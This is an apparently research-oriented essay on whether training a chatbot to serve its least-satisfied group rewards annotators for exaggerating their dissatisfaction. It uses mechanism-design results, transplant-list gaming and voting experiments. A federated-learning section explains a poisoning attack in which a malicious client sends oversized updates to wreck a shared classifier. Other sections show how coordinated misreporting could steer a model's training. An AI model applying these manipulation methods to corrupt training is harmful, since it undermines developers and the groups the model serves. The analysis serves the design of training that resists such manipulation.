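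Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, measured this problem with two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers, people who gave worthless answers to get paid. One had 19 spammers among 123 people rating the safety of conversations, and the other had 40 among 207 people answering questions about their work. The team ranked everyone by three standard reliability measures and removed the lowest-scoring people first.

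The filters often removed honest annotators who disagreed instead of the spammers. Most spammers' labels looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, but the filters work best against random answers. Results were best when the researchers removed fewer than 5% of annotators. When they removed more, the average labels moved further from those of the honest annotators.

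Such errors are worse when exaggeration is rare. In an original example, suppose 150 of 1,000 annotators belong to a sincerely dissatisfied minority. A filter flags 80% of exaggerators, 40% of the sincere minority (whose labels look similar), and 2% of everyone else.

| Exaggerators among the 1,000 | Exaggerators flagged | Sincere minority flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
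|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 60 | 17 | 9% |
| 50 | 40 | 60 | 16 | 34% |
| 150 | 120 | 60 | 14 | 62% |

With 50 exaggerators, about two-thirds of the people the filter flags are honest, and most of those belong to the minority. The filter would do worse if the exaggerators imitated the minority perfectly. It would then flag 80% of both groups, and only 23% of its flags would be correct. The spammer shares that Fleisig and colleagues report, 15% and 19%, are weak evidence of how many annotators exaggerate for influence, so a developer does not know which row of the table applies.

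Under a worst-group objective, these errors also change whom training helps. Suppose a group has 20 members who score the chatbot's behavior at 0.2 and 10 who score it at 0.8, for an average of 0.4. If a filter removes half of the dissatisfied members, the average rises to 0.5. Another group averaging 0.45 then becomes the least satisfied, so training prioritizes that group over people who honestly reported that the chatbot served them badly.

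Modelling each group's opinions separately reduces the harm. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method for detecting unreliable annotators that allows different groups to hold different views. In simulations with 10% spam, the method needed more annotations per question to recover the opinions of smaller minorities. It addresses spam, but a group that coordinated its exaggeration would appear to have a distinct opinion. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence from outside the labels, such as how long people spend on a task, or test questions with known answers. These measures are also better at catching careless annotators than strategic ones, who can take their time and answer the test questions correctly.

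All these checks require individual labels, which developers do not always keep. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2, a well-known dataset, originally contained only the average score from five annotators. The paper calls on developers to release each annotator's preferences, but acknowledges that it is still hard to tell real differences of opinion from errors.

### What changes when inconsistent raters are removed

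Ghafouri and colleagues show how much filtering out annotators can change the result, even when the filter doesn't target a minority. They studied the 100 PluriHarms annotators and called a person inconsistent if their harm ratings varied more among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, than in random sets of that person's ratings. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts from harmful to not harmful or the reverse.

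The verdicts changed because the inconsistent raters were also more lenient, with the more consistent half rating prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Raters' backgrounds explained almost none of the difference in consistency, so the filter did not single out a demographic group, but it did favor the stricter raters. In a separate simulation that drew five raters at a time, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper does not relate these counts to the 18.6% figure.

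The change does not show that the filtered verdicts are better. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity, so a careful rater who separates mild cases from serious ones may look inconsistent by this measure. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward models. Filtering could also help people who exaggerate. An annotator who gives every privacy prompt the highest harm rating has no variation within that theme, and so would look like one of the most reliable people in the dataset.

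## Whether maximizing the minimum is easier to manipulate than averaging

Switching to an average of the groups' scores to avoid feigned dissatisfaction would still reward exaggeration, though usually of the opposite kind. Under an average, a group gains by overstating how much it cares about getting its way, whereas under a worst-group objective it gains by looking badly served. Which objective is easier to manipulate depends on what the groups are allowed to report and how much a group that lies knows about the others.

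### Overstating a preference

In the earlier example by Kleine Buening and colleagues, one annotator ruins an averaging method by lying but gains almost nothing. In a rough version with eleven annotators, ten value answer *a* at 0.1 each and answer *b* at 0, while the eleventh values *b* at 0.01 and *a* at 0. If everyone is honest, averaging picks *a*, for a total satisfaction of 1. If the eleventh annotator claims that *b* is worth slightly more than 1, averaging picks *b*, the liar gains 0.01, and total satisfaction falls to 0.01.

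An original calculation applies a worst-group objective to the same reports. The eleventh annotator is one group, the other ten are another, and the chatbot can alternate between answers.

| Eleventh annotator's claimed value for *b* | How often averaging gives *b* | How often the worst-group objective gives *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Never | 99% |
| 0.01 (the truth) | Never | 91% |
| Slightly more than 1 | Always | 9% |

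Exaggerating satisfaction with *b* succeeds under averaging but backfires under the worst-group objective, because a group that seems delighted with *b* needs very little of it to match the others. Understating satisfaction works instead. But even when everyone is honest, the worst-group developer gives *b* 91% of the time, because the eleventh annotator gains so little from *b* that it takes a lot to bring them level with the others. Total satisfaction is then about 0.1. Switching to the worst-group objective to prevent the exaggeration would therefore lose most of the satisfaction that the exaggeration could destroy.

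The example also relies on one person being able to claim ten times what anyone else feels. If no score could exceed 0.1, *a* would beat *b* by 1 to 0.1 even if the eleventh annotator claimed the maximum. In the published proof, each of the other annotators cares less as more of them are added, so one person's largest possible claim always matches the others' combined total.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the farmers' false dislike of irrigation also works under averaging if the fishers care only about irrigation. The balanced answer is then worth 0.5 to each group, and the farmers' answer is worth 0.75 to the farmers and nothing to the fishers. Under averaging, the farmers get their answer if they score the balanced one below 0.25. Under the worst-group objective, if the chatbot must always give the same answer, they have to score it below 0, because the fishers score the farmers'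 answer at 0. In the original valley, where the fishers found the farmers' answer tolerable, a score below 0.375 was enough under the worst-group objective. So when a chatbot must settle on one answer, maximizing the minimum can be harder to manipulate than averaging if the liar's preferred answer is very bad for another group.

### When everyone exaggerates toward an average

Each of these examples has one liar. In *The Battling Influencers Game*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) analyze what happens when everyone is strategic. Several influencers each send a position to a receiver, who computes a weighted sum of the positions using fixed weights. Each influencer wants the result to be as close as possible to their own target. The influencers could be companies competing for a customer's attention, or people supplying data to align an AI model.

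Suppose positions run from 0 to 6, the receiver takes a simple average, and two influencers have targets of 1 and 4. Honest reports produce 2.5. The second influencer would have to report 7 to raise the average to 4, so they report the maximum, 6, and the average becomes 3.5. The first influencer then reports the minimum, 0, and the average falls to 3. Neither influencer gets their target or can do better by changing only their own report.

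If the targets are 1 and 2 instead, the first influencer still reports 0. The second reports 4, which makes the average exactly 2. The second influencer gets what they want by reporting a number on the high side of the scale, although their target is on the low side.

Wu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If all the targets differ, in any stable outcome where nobody randomizes, every influencer except at most one exaggerates as far as the rules allow. This is because an influencer who still has room to move in every direction will keep adjusting until the receiver lands on their target, and the receiver cannot land on two different targets.

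The influencers don't need to know one another's targets, because they can reach a stable outcome by taking turns responding to the latest reports. They need even less information if they want to push the receiver as far as possible in some direction, rather than to a particular point, because the most extreme report is then best whatever the others do.

Averaging positions, as the game does, gives the same result as maximizing average satisfaction if each group's satisfaction falls with the square of its distance from its ideal. Under that assumption, a developer who maximizes the satisfaction of the least-satisfied group would choose the midpoint between the two most extreme reports. With two groups, that midpoint is also the average, so both objectives create the same incentive to exaggerate.

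With more groups, a single group's lie moves the result more under the worst-group objective than under averaging. Suppose nine groups have an ideal of 3 and a tenth has an ideal of 4. If everyone is honest, averaging gives 3.1 and the worst-group objective gives the midpoint of the extremes, 3.5. The tenth group can move the midpoint to 4 by claiming 5. Under averaging, claiming 6 would raise the result only to 3.3, and the group would have to claim 13 to get 4. Adding more groups reduces a lie's effect on the average, but not its effect on the midpoint when the lie sets one of the extremes.

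### Lies that improve the worst case

*Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, by Psomas and Verma, compares the two objectives for dividing goods that cannot be split. A rule is obviously manipulable if a lie can improve someone's best or worst case. When each person's values for the goods add up to 1, maximizing the minimum is obviously manipulable for any number of people. Maximizing the sum, which for a fixed group is the same as maximizing the average, is obviously manipulable with two people but not with three or more, given a suitable way of breaking ties.

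To see why the minimum fails, suppose Ana and Ben have to divide a bicycle and a lamp. Ana values the bicycle at 0.7 and the lamp at 0.3. The organizer first makes sure that as many people as possible get something they say they value, then maximizes the lowest value anyone receives. If Ana is honest, her worst case is that Ben claims to want only the bicycle. The organizer then has to give him the bicycle and Ana the lamp, which is worth 0.3 to her.

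Ana could instead claim to value only the bicycle. If Ben puts any value on the lamp, she gets the bicycle, worth 0.7. If Ben makes the same claim as she does, a coin toss to break the tie gives her an expected 0.35. The lie therefore raises her worst case from 0.3 to 0.35, and she doesn't need to know anything about Ben to use it. An organizer could break ties in Ben's favor, but then Ben would have the obvious lie instead.

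With three people and four items, a smaller lie is enough. Someone who values the items at 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 might get only the last one after an honest report. If they claim the last item is worthless and the others are worth a third each, the organizer has to give them at least one of the better items, which raises their worst case from 0.1 to 0.3.

Maximizing the sum gives each item to whoever reports the highest value for it. With three or more people, the worst case for anyone, whether or not they lie, is to get nothing, because one rival can outbid them on their favorite item and another on everything else. In the best case, an honest person gets everything except their least-liked item, and lying can't improve on that because everyone has the same total value to spread across the items.

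Passing this test is weak evidence that people will be honest. Psomas and Verma note that maximizing the sum also passes, even with two people, if reports don't have to add up to a fixed total. Whatever a person reports, their best case is then winning everything and their worst is losing everything. But under that rule anyone could take all the items by reporting large enough numbers.

Even with a fixed total, the sum can reward a lie that the minimum does not, as an original example shows.

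| | Bicycle | Lamp | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, true values | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ana, false report | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cleo | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If Ana is honest, both rules give Ben the bicycle, Ana the lamp and Cleo the radio. If she sends the false report, maximizing the sum also gives her the bicycle. Her true total doubles to 0.8 and Ben gets nothing. When the rule maximizes the minimum, Ben and Cleo must each get something, so Ana gets exactly one item whatever she reports, and no item is worth more to her than the lamp. Lying when the rule maximizes the sum helps her only because she can guess that Ben's value for the bicycle is below 0.55. Psomas and Verma's test excludes lies that need such guesses.

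### From divided goods to a shared chatbot

Ana's lie works because the organizer must give her something, and her lie narrows what that can be. A developer instead gives every group the same chatbot. An original calculation shows when the contrast between maximizing the minimum and averaging still holds in that setting.

Suppose the developer rescales every group's scores to run from 0 to 1, and the chatbot can alternate between styles. Group A from the earlier three-style example then gives 1 to its favorite, *b*, 0.5 to the compromise, *a*, and 0 to *c*. With only one other group, an honest A always gets at least 0.5. No lie can guarantee A more, because the other group can limit A to 0.5 by claiming to value only *c*. In the best case, an honest A also gets its favorite all the time, so A has no obvious lie under the worst-group objective here.

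With two other groups, it does. Suppose one of them claims to value only *c* and the other only *a*. If A is honest, the developer gives *a* and *c* 40% of the time each and *b* 20% of the time, and A's satisfaction is 0.4. If A instead claims to value only *b*, the developer gives each style a third of the time, and A's true satisfaction is 0.5. Whatever the others report, this lie guarantees A at least 0.5, because a developer who believes that A gets nothing from the compromise gives it more of its favorite style.

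Averaging passes the same test when there are two other groups. Both might claim to value only *c*, which would then win whatever A reported. So the pattern that Psomas and Verma found carries over to a shared chatbot with three or more groups, at least in this example. But in both settings, averaging passes partly because it guarantees an honest participant nothing, so it lacks the guarantee that a liar could exploit under a rule that protects people.

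### Where putting the worst off first is truthful

Some egalitarian rules give nobody a reason to lie. Suppose three farmers share a pump that can run for 12 hours, and their ideal amounts are 2, 5 and 10 hours. Each farmer likes an amount less the further it is from their ideal. The *uniform rule* sets a common cap and gives everyone their ideal amount or the cap, whichever is smaller. Here the cap is 5 hours, so the farmers get 2, 5 and 5. The third farmer would still get 5 hours if they claimed to need 20, and would get less if they claimed less than 5. If the hours were instead divided in proportion to the claims, claiming 20 rather than 10 would increase that farmer's share from 7.1 hours to 8.9.

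The uniform rule equalizes hours, not satisfaction. An organizer can measure hours without asking farmers how they feel, so a farmer cannot make themselves look worse off than the others. A developer has no comparable measure of how much of a chatbot each group gets.

Chandramouli and Sethuraman (2011), in *Groupstrategyproofness of the Egalitarian Mechanism for Constrained Rationing Problems*, study a more general version in which suppliers can send goods only to customers they are linked to. They prove that even a coalition cannot benefit by misreporting its members' ideal amounts. Participants can sometimes still benefit by hiding other private information. In one example, the rule requires a supplier who wants to send 1 unit to send 2, because two customers depend on that supplier. If the supplier conceals one of the links, it has to send only 1.

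Their model also covers a case that the economists Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin studied, in which each person wants one match and finds every possible partner either acceptable or not. *Multi-unit Assignment under Dichotomous Preferences* (2017) considers similar yes-or-no preferences when people can receive several items, and proves that no coalition can gain by misreporting under *leximin*, the worst-off-first rule that Goel and Krishnaswamy study.

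Suppose Ana can work on Monday or Tuesday and Ben only on Monday. The leximin rule gives Ana the Tuesday shift and Ben the Monday shift. If Ana claims that she can work only on Monday, she has to share that shift with Ben and gets half a shift on average instead of a whole one. The lie that helped her get the bicycle fails here because all acceptable shifts are equally good to her. She has no preference between them to exaggerate, and rejecting one only gives the organizer fewer ways to help her.

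This protection disappears when everyone shares the outcome. In *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores*, Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2025) study residents who vote on a series of public projects by saying which ones they object to. Each resident wants as few objectionable projects as possible. They prove that no rule that minimizes the number of objectionable projects for the worst-off resident is strategyproof, even though residents can't report how strongly they object.

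Their counterexample can be adapted to a chatbot. Suppose three groups, A, B and C, care about two questions. On the first, all three accept only the same answer. On the second, each group accepts only its own answer. If everyone is honest, the developer gives the agreed answer to the first question and has to disappoint two groups on the second. Say it picks B's answer. Group A could have falsely claimed that no answer to the first question was acceptable to it. A would then appear to have one complaint already, and the developer could avoid giving it another only by choosing A's answer to the second question.

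A group that shares a chatbot with others can complain about answers it likes without giving them up. Group A falsely rejects an answer and still gets it because the other groups accept it, whereas Ana lost her chance of the Tuesday shift when she rejected it. Yes-or-no reports keep a group from exaggerating how strongly it dislikes any one answer, but over many questions it can still exaggerate how many answers it dislikes.

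Minimizing the total number of complaints is harder to manipulate in this model. The developer then decides each question separately, so a false complaint about one question has no effect on another. Elkind and colleagues prove that no individual can gain by lying, but coalitions still can. In their example, five people face the same choice between two options three times. Three of them object to the first option once each, on different occasions, and the other two object to the second option every time. If everyone reports honestly, the first option wins every time. If the three all claim to object to it every time, they outvote the other two and the second option wins. Each of the three avoids the one outcome they disliked, while the other two get three outcomes they object to instead of none.

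An average over individual annotators may therefore resist manipulation by any one of them but not by a group that coordinates, which makes averaging less useful to a developer whose annotators belong to organized groups. Elkind and colleagues prove that, under both rules, finding a profitable lie can be computationally intractable in the hardest cases, but the lies in these examples are easy to find.

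### Bad data and malicious participants

Unintentional errors also affect the two objectives differently. Suppose ten groups all have a satisfaction of 0.6, and a data error makes one of them look like 0.3. The average falls only to 0.57, but the minimum falls to 0.3 and training focuses on that group. If the error makes the group look like 0.9 instead, the average rises to 0.63 and the minimum stays at 0.6.

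Measurement noise has a similar effect. Suppose ten groups are equally satisfied, but their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest score will be about 0.15 too low on average, while the average of all ten scores will typically be off by only about 0.03. A worst-group objective can therefore prioritize a group whose score was lowest only by chance.

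Some of the closest evidence comes from *federated learning*, where several participants, called clients, train one model together without sharing their data. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them. In *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022) call the standard method utilitarian because it minimizes the clients' average loss. They call a method egalitarian if it minimizes the worst client's loss. They warn that if the worst client has few samples, the egalitarian method may fit those samples without learning what the client needs. They observed this in their experiments, where no client was trying to deceive the server.

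Their own method is a compromise that gives each client an influence proportional to $1/(M-f)$, where $f$ is the client's loss and $M$ is a constant above it. A client can still gain influence by exaggerating its loss. If $M$ is 2 and a client makes its loss look like 1.5 instead of 1, its influence relative to the others doubles. The method resembles maximizing the product of everyone's satisfaction, and Psomas and Verma prove that dividing goods by that rule is obviously manipulable too.

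Rance and Svoboda (2023), in *Attacks on Fairness in Federated Learning*, tested an attack on averaging. One malicious client tried to make a shared image classifier recognize two of ten kinds of image well and the other eight poorly. It estimated what the honest clients would send, then sent an update large enough to cancel theirs. For example, if nine honest clients would each raise a number in the model by 1 and the attacker wants it to fall by 1, the attacker sends −19, and the ten updates average −1. The influencers in the game by Wu and colleagues exaggerate for the same reason.

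The researchers let the honest clients train normally for 80 rounds before the attack began.

| Clients, including the attacker | Favored images, no attack | Favored images, attack | Other images, no attack | Other images, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.45% | 93.35% | 90.67% | 0.34% |
| 10 | 94.35% | 91.60% | 90.19% | 0.73% |
| 30 | 91.30% | 87.05% | 85.67% | 0.11% |

Accuracy on the neglected images collapsed even with 29 honest clients, so averaging over many participants gives little protection if one of them can send an update of any size. Limiting the size of updates would help. In the example with ten clients, if no update could change the number by more than 1, the attacker could lower the average only from 1 to 0.8.

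This was sabotage, however. Accuracy on the attacker's favored images rose by less than one percentage point with three clients and fell with ten or thirty. Rance and Svoboda point out that a client who only wanted better results on those images could train a model alone, so this attacker benefits only by harming competitors. But great damage can also occur without a motive to sabotage. In the example by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the annotator destroyed nearly all the satisfaction purely out of self-interest, for a gain of 0.01.

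Rance and Svoboda did not test a worst-client objective. Such an objective might resist their attack if every client reported its loss honestly, because the neglected images would raise the honest clients' losses and training would shift weight toward those clients. But an attacker who could also report a false loss would only need to report the highest one. The server would then give the attacker all the weight, and the attacker would not need to estimate or cancel any other client's update.

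## Whether people exaggerate when the worst off come first

An incentive to exaggerate affects training only if annotators act on it. To exploit a worst-group objective, they have to care about the finished model and understand the rule well enough to choose a lie that helps. In a large group, they also have to act together.

None of the studies below observed people giving feedback under a worst-group objective. Developers seldom train models this way, so people have had few chances to exploit it. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who trained an AI under other rules, hospitals that competed for donated livers, and volunteers in voting experiments.

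### People who know they are training an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so turning down a low offer costs the second player money. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, told some players that their choices would train an AI to make such offers. These players changed their behavior to teach the AI to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. The change persisted when they played again later, knowing that their choices would no longer train an AI.

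The research consisted of five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people and payouts of $1 to $6, according to Washington University in St. Louis's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). Players who reject an offer they would otherwise take are trying to shape a model, as are the valley's farmers when they reject a balanced answer they find acceptable.

But the players may not have planned this. The researchers did not ask about motives, and Kool told WashU that participants may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Three later experiments support this explanation. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), people trained an AI that would respond to offers in a later session. A calculating player would have accepted low offers, which paid money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later, but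 participants rejected unfair offers.

These results make elaborate scheming look less likely, but a worst-group objective can also reward people who don't scheme. A group can look badly served if its members simply reject anything that falls short of what they want.

People also adapt when they know which behavior an algorithm tracks. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) and gave 750 people different descriptions of how it learned their tastes. Participants told that it mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it mainly used listening time. The researchers also told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and this half behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure.

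In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants described adapting their behavior on real platforms. Some said they ignored content they liked so that the platform wouldn't show them too much of it, which is a way of understating satisfaction. But these users were trying to improve recommendations that only they would receive. The experiment shows that ordinary people notice and use information about an algorithm, but not that they would use it at other people's expense.

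### What disclosing the rule might do

Information about a model can change how annotators label even when they aren't trying to deceive anyone. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare 15 pairs of driving videos to help improve a self-driving car. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, and both obeyed the law. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video.

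The researchers recruited 259 people and analyzed 46 in each group after removing those who failed attention checks. The analysis included only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the difference was small. If one person is picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious ratings. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

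Participants in the study were not told how training would combine their labels, so it offers only indirect evidence about the effects of disclosing a worst-group objective. It suggests that a change in labels after such a disclosure would not prove dishonesty. An annotator who learns that the model will serve the least-satisfied group might sincerely start judging answers by how they affect other people.

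Dandekar and colleagues recommend informing annotators about the model's limits, or showing them its current behavior between rounds of training. They distinguish this from manipulation, where a developer shows a misleading selection of behavior to steer the labels. With a worst-group objective, even an honest demonstration has a drawback, because annotators who see the model change after each round can learn which labels change its behavior.

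Many people would ignore a disclosure. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) reports two further experiments with the ultimatum game, in which most participants agreed to AI training but chose not to read how it would use their data. Those who agreed without reading behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read rejected more unfair offers. Because participants chose whether to read, the two groups may have differed to begin with.

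A few readers could still affect the outcome. In the earlier sliding choice between groups A and B, the setting moved by 0.05 in A's favor when just one of A's ten members understated their satisfaction by 1. The effect could be much larger if a few readers wrote simple instructions for everyone else.

### The liver waiting list

American liver transplant policy put the worst off first, which gave the people reporting on them a reason to exaggerate. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care ranked ahead of all other patients on the local waiting list for a liver. Doctors decided who went into intensive care, so a transplant center could improve a patient's position by admitting them there. The new policy ignored intensive care and ranked patients by a score based on three blood tests, which are much harder to manipulate.

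*Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) compared the year before the change with the year after. The share of liver recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.38% to 13.38%, although the average recipient's illness score rose from 18.32 to 20.01. If doctors had been admitting patients to intensive care only for medical reasons, that share should have risen as recipients got sicker.

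The change was largest where several centers drew on the same supply of livers.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with one center | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with several centers | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Illness score of intensive-care recipients, one center | 29.35 | 30.73 |
| Illness score of intensive-care recipients, several centers | 26.00 | 31.26 |

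Before the reform, intensive-care recipients were healthier in areas with several centers than in areas with one, but afterwards this difference disappeared. A center without local rivals had less to gain from gaming, since most livers stayed in the area where they were donated. Snyder cautions that these comparisons do not prove that competition caused the gaming, because nobody assigned centers to areas at random.

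Snyder recounts press reports that patients whom the University of Illinois had listed as in intensive care spent weekends at home, and that one was at a restaurant when a liver became available. Medicare, the federal health insurance program, fined the university $2 million.

The gaming may not have changed who received livers. Snyder found no evidence that centers with more competitors had diverted livers to healthier patients before the reform. One explanation is that each center moved its own sickest patients into intensive care, so the exaggeration canceled out. The old rules also used clinical scores to rank patients within intensive care, which preserved some information about who was sickest. However, Snyder's test compares areas with different numbers of centers, so it could miss a distortion that affected all areas equally.

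A chatbot developer might have no equivalent of those clinical scores. When both groups in the sliding choice exaggerated as much as a limit allowed, the developer could no longer tell which group was worse off. The transplant case is therefore strong evidence that professionals will exaggerate need under a worst-off-first rule, but weak evidence that the exaggeration would be harmless in training.

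The reform suggests basing priority on something that is hard to fake. Snyder describes a similar result for heart transplants, where Scanlon and colleagues (2004) found that areas with more centers listed more patients in the most urgent category. The pattern disappeared after 1999, when the criteria became less subjective. Blood tests can replace a doctor's judgment of illness. This remedy is harder to apply to the fishers because no laboratory test measures how satisfied they are with an answer.

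### How far people exaggerate in voting experiments

Laboratory experiments can measure exaggeration directly because the researchers assign each person's preferences. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, placed 120 people in groups of five to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Each person had an ideal division and earned more the closer the result came to it. Some groups used the average of the five proposals, while others used the median for each project, adjusted so the amounts added up to 100.

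Under averaging, only 6% of votes were honest. For example, a person who ideally wanted to give the second project 65 units did best by proposing all 100. People quickly learned to exaggerate. When they didn't know one another's preferences, the share of honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, excluding one role in which honesty was the predicted strategy. After the first round, almost half of the votes were the best possible reply to the previous result. People could work out that reply from the previous result and their own last vote.

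Under the median rule, 19% of votes were honest. Most people had nothing to gain from lying, but many lied when it made no difference to the result. Some wrote in a questionnaire that they had tried to irritate the others. Removing the gain from exaggeration therefore reduces exaggeration but doesn't guarantee honest data, which is a problem for a developer who also wants to use the labels for other purposes.

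Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, gave people more practice. They had 135 students vote in groups of five for a number from 1 to 100, usually for 80 rounds. Each student knew the others' ideal numbers and could watch their votes change before the round closed. One voting rule averaged all the votes, another dropped the highest and lowest before averaging, and a third took the median.

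Most votes under the two averaging rules were at 1 or 100. With simple averaging, the result was on average 4.6 points from the prediction for fully strategic voters and 8.5 points from the result of honest voting. Dropping the highest and lowest votes did not stop people from exaggerating. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), reports that discarding extreme votes raised the average payoff but lowered the smallest one, which is a reason against discarding them if a developer wants to protect the worst off.

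Neither experiment used a rule that maximized the lowest payoff, so the following example is an original calculation of what the same behavior would do under one. Suppose five people have ideal numbers of 5, 15, 25, 30 and 60, and dissatisfaction grows with distance from the ideal. A rule that puts the worst off first would choose the midpoint between the lowest and highest votes. Honest votes give 32.5, which is 27.5 points from the ideals of the two people at the ends. If those two people vote 1 and 100 instead, the midpoint becomes 50.5, and the person who wanted 5 is 45.5 points away. Neither of them can get a result closer to their ideal by changing only their own vote. If voters exaggerated as readily as these students did, the worst-off person would be much worse off than under honest voting.

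### Whether people would find a lie that works

The students mostly found lies whose direction was obvious. In one of the set-ups by Puppe and Rollmann, two of the five people would have done best under averaging by putting all the money into a project other than the one their ideal favored most. Only 11% of votes in that set-up matched the predicted strategy, compared with 36% overall. Under the median, one person in each of two of the four set-ups could have gotten their ideal result through a more complicated lie, but nobody found it.

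Under a worst-group objective, the lie that helps a group can be easy or hard to think of. If groups report scores, a group can simply lower all of its own, which takes little knowledge of other groups. With pairwise labels, the effect of lying is harder to predict. In the earlier example where a chatbot moves from a bland answer toward A's favorite or B's, an annotator might naturally choose the favorite even more consistently. Suppose A's annotators raise their rate from 88% to 98%, and the developer measures each group's gain over the starting model. A then looks easier to please, and the chatbot gives A's favorite a third of the time instead of half. Pretending to be nearly indifferent would have raised that share to 80%, but few people are likely to think of doing so without knowing what the developer counts as zero.

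Rejecting a compromise comes more naturally, and annotators can do it through comparisons. It can still backfire if another group's favorite replaces the compromise. The students could correct such mistakes because they saw a result after every round. Annotators would learn much more slowly if they waited months for a new model, which might also differ in many other ways.

### Paid annotators and organized communities

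The table compares the human evidence with two settings where developers might collect feedback. The entries for annotators and communities are assumptions about ordinary conditions, not measurements.

| | Gain from lying | Repetition | Knowledge | Cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant centers before 2002 | A liver for the center's own patient | About one transplant a week | The priority rule | An intensive-care bed and the risk of a fine |
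| Students in voting experiments | A small cash payment | 24 to 80 rounds | Each result, and often everyone's preferences | None |
| Paid annotators who don't use the model | None, unless someone pays them to lie | Many labels, but little sight of the results | Their own labels and instructions | The risk of losing work |
| Communities that use the model | Answers that suit their members | Each new version of the model | The rule, if the developer publishes it | Members' time and the risk of exclusion |

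Paid annotators with no stake in the model have little reason to exaggerate to influence it. They may label carelessly or choose whatever they think the employer wants, but neither habit consistently favors one group. An annotator who uses the model might still decide that lying isn't worth the risk. If lying carries a 1% chance of losing $800 of future work, it costs $8 on average. In the earlier example, a lie was worth only 50 cents to a member of a group of 1,000.

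Another obstacle in a large community is that each member gains little from their own exaggeration. If all 1,000 members subtract 1 from their scores, the setting moves by 0.5, which is worth $500 to each of them at the earlier rate of $1,000 per unit of satisfaction. But any one member could stay honest and lose only 50 cents of that, so a purely selfish person would leave the effort to others. Transplant centers did not have this problem, because a center that exaggerated helped its own patient directly. Neither did the voting groups, because with only five people in each, every vote mattered.

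People aren't purely selfish, however. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool found that participants would give up money to make an AI fairer. Members of a community who believe a chatbot treats them unjustly might likewise exaggerate to make it fairer, even if their own labels barely affect the result. They may not see this as lying. They also wouldn't need to understand the training objective if an organizer told them to reject every compromise.

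Exaggeration is most likely where one representative reports for a whole group. Sun and colleagues consider departments or hospitals that each submit a complete reward model, and the method by Srewa and colleagues lets each group send the developer its own scores. A group's manager could lower every score in a few minutes, without persuading any members to join in, and do it again when the developer trains the next version. Transplant centers had a similar opportunity before 2002, when they could raise a patient's priority by admitting the patient to intensive care, but the manager would only need to change the scores.
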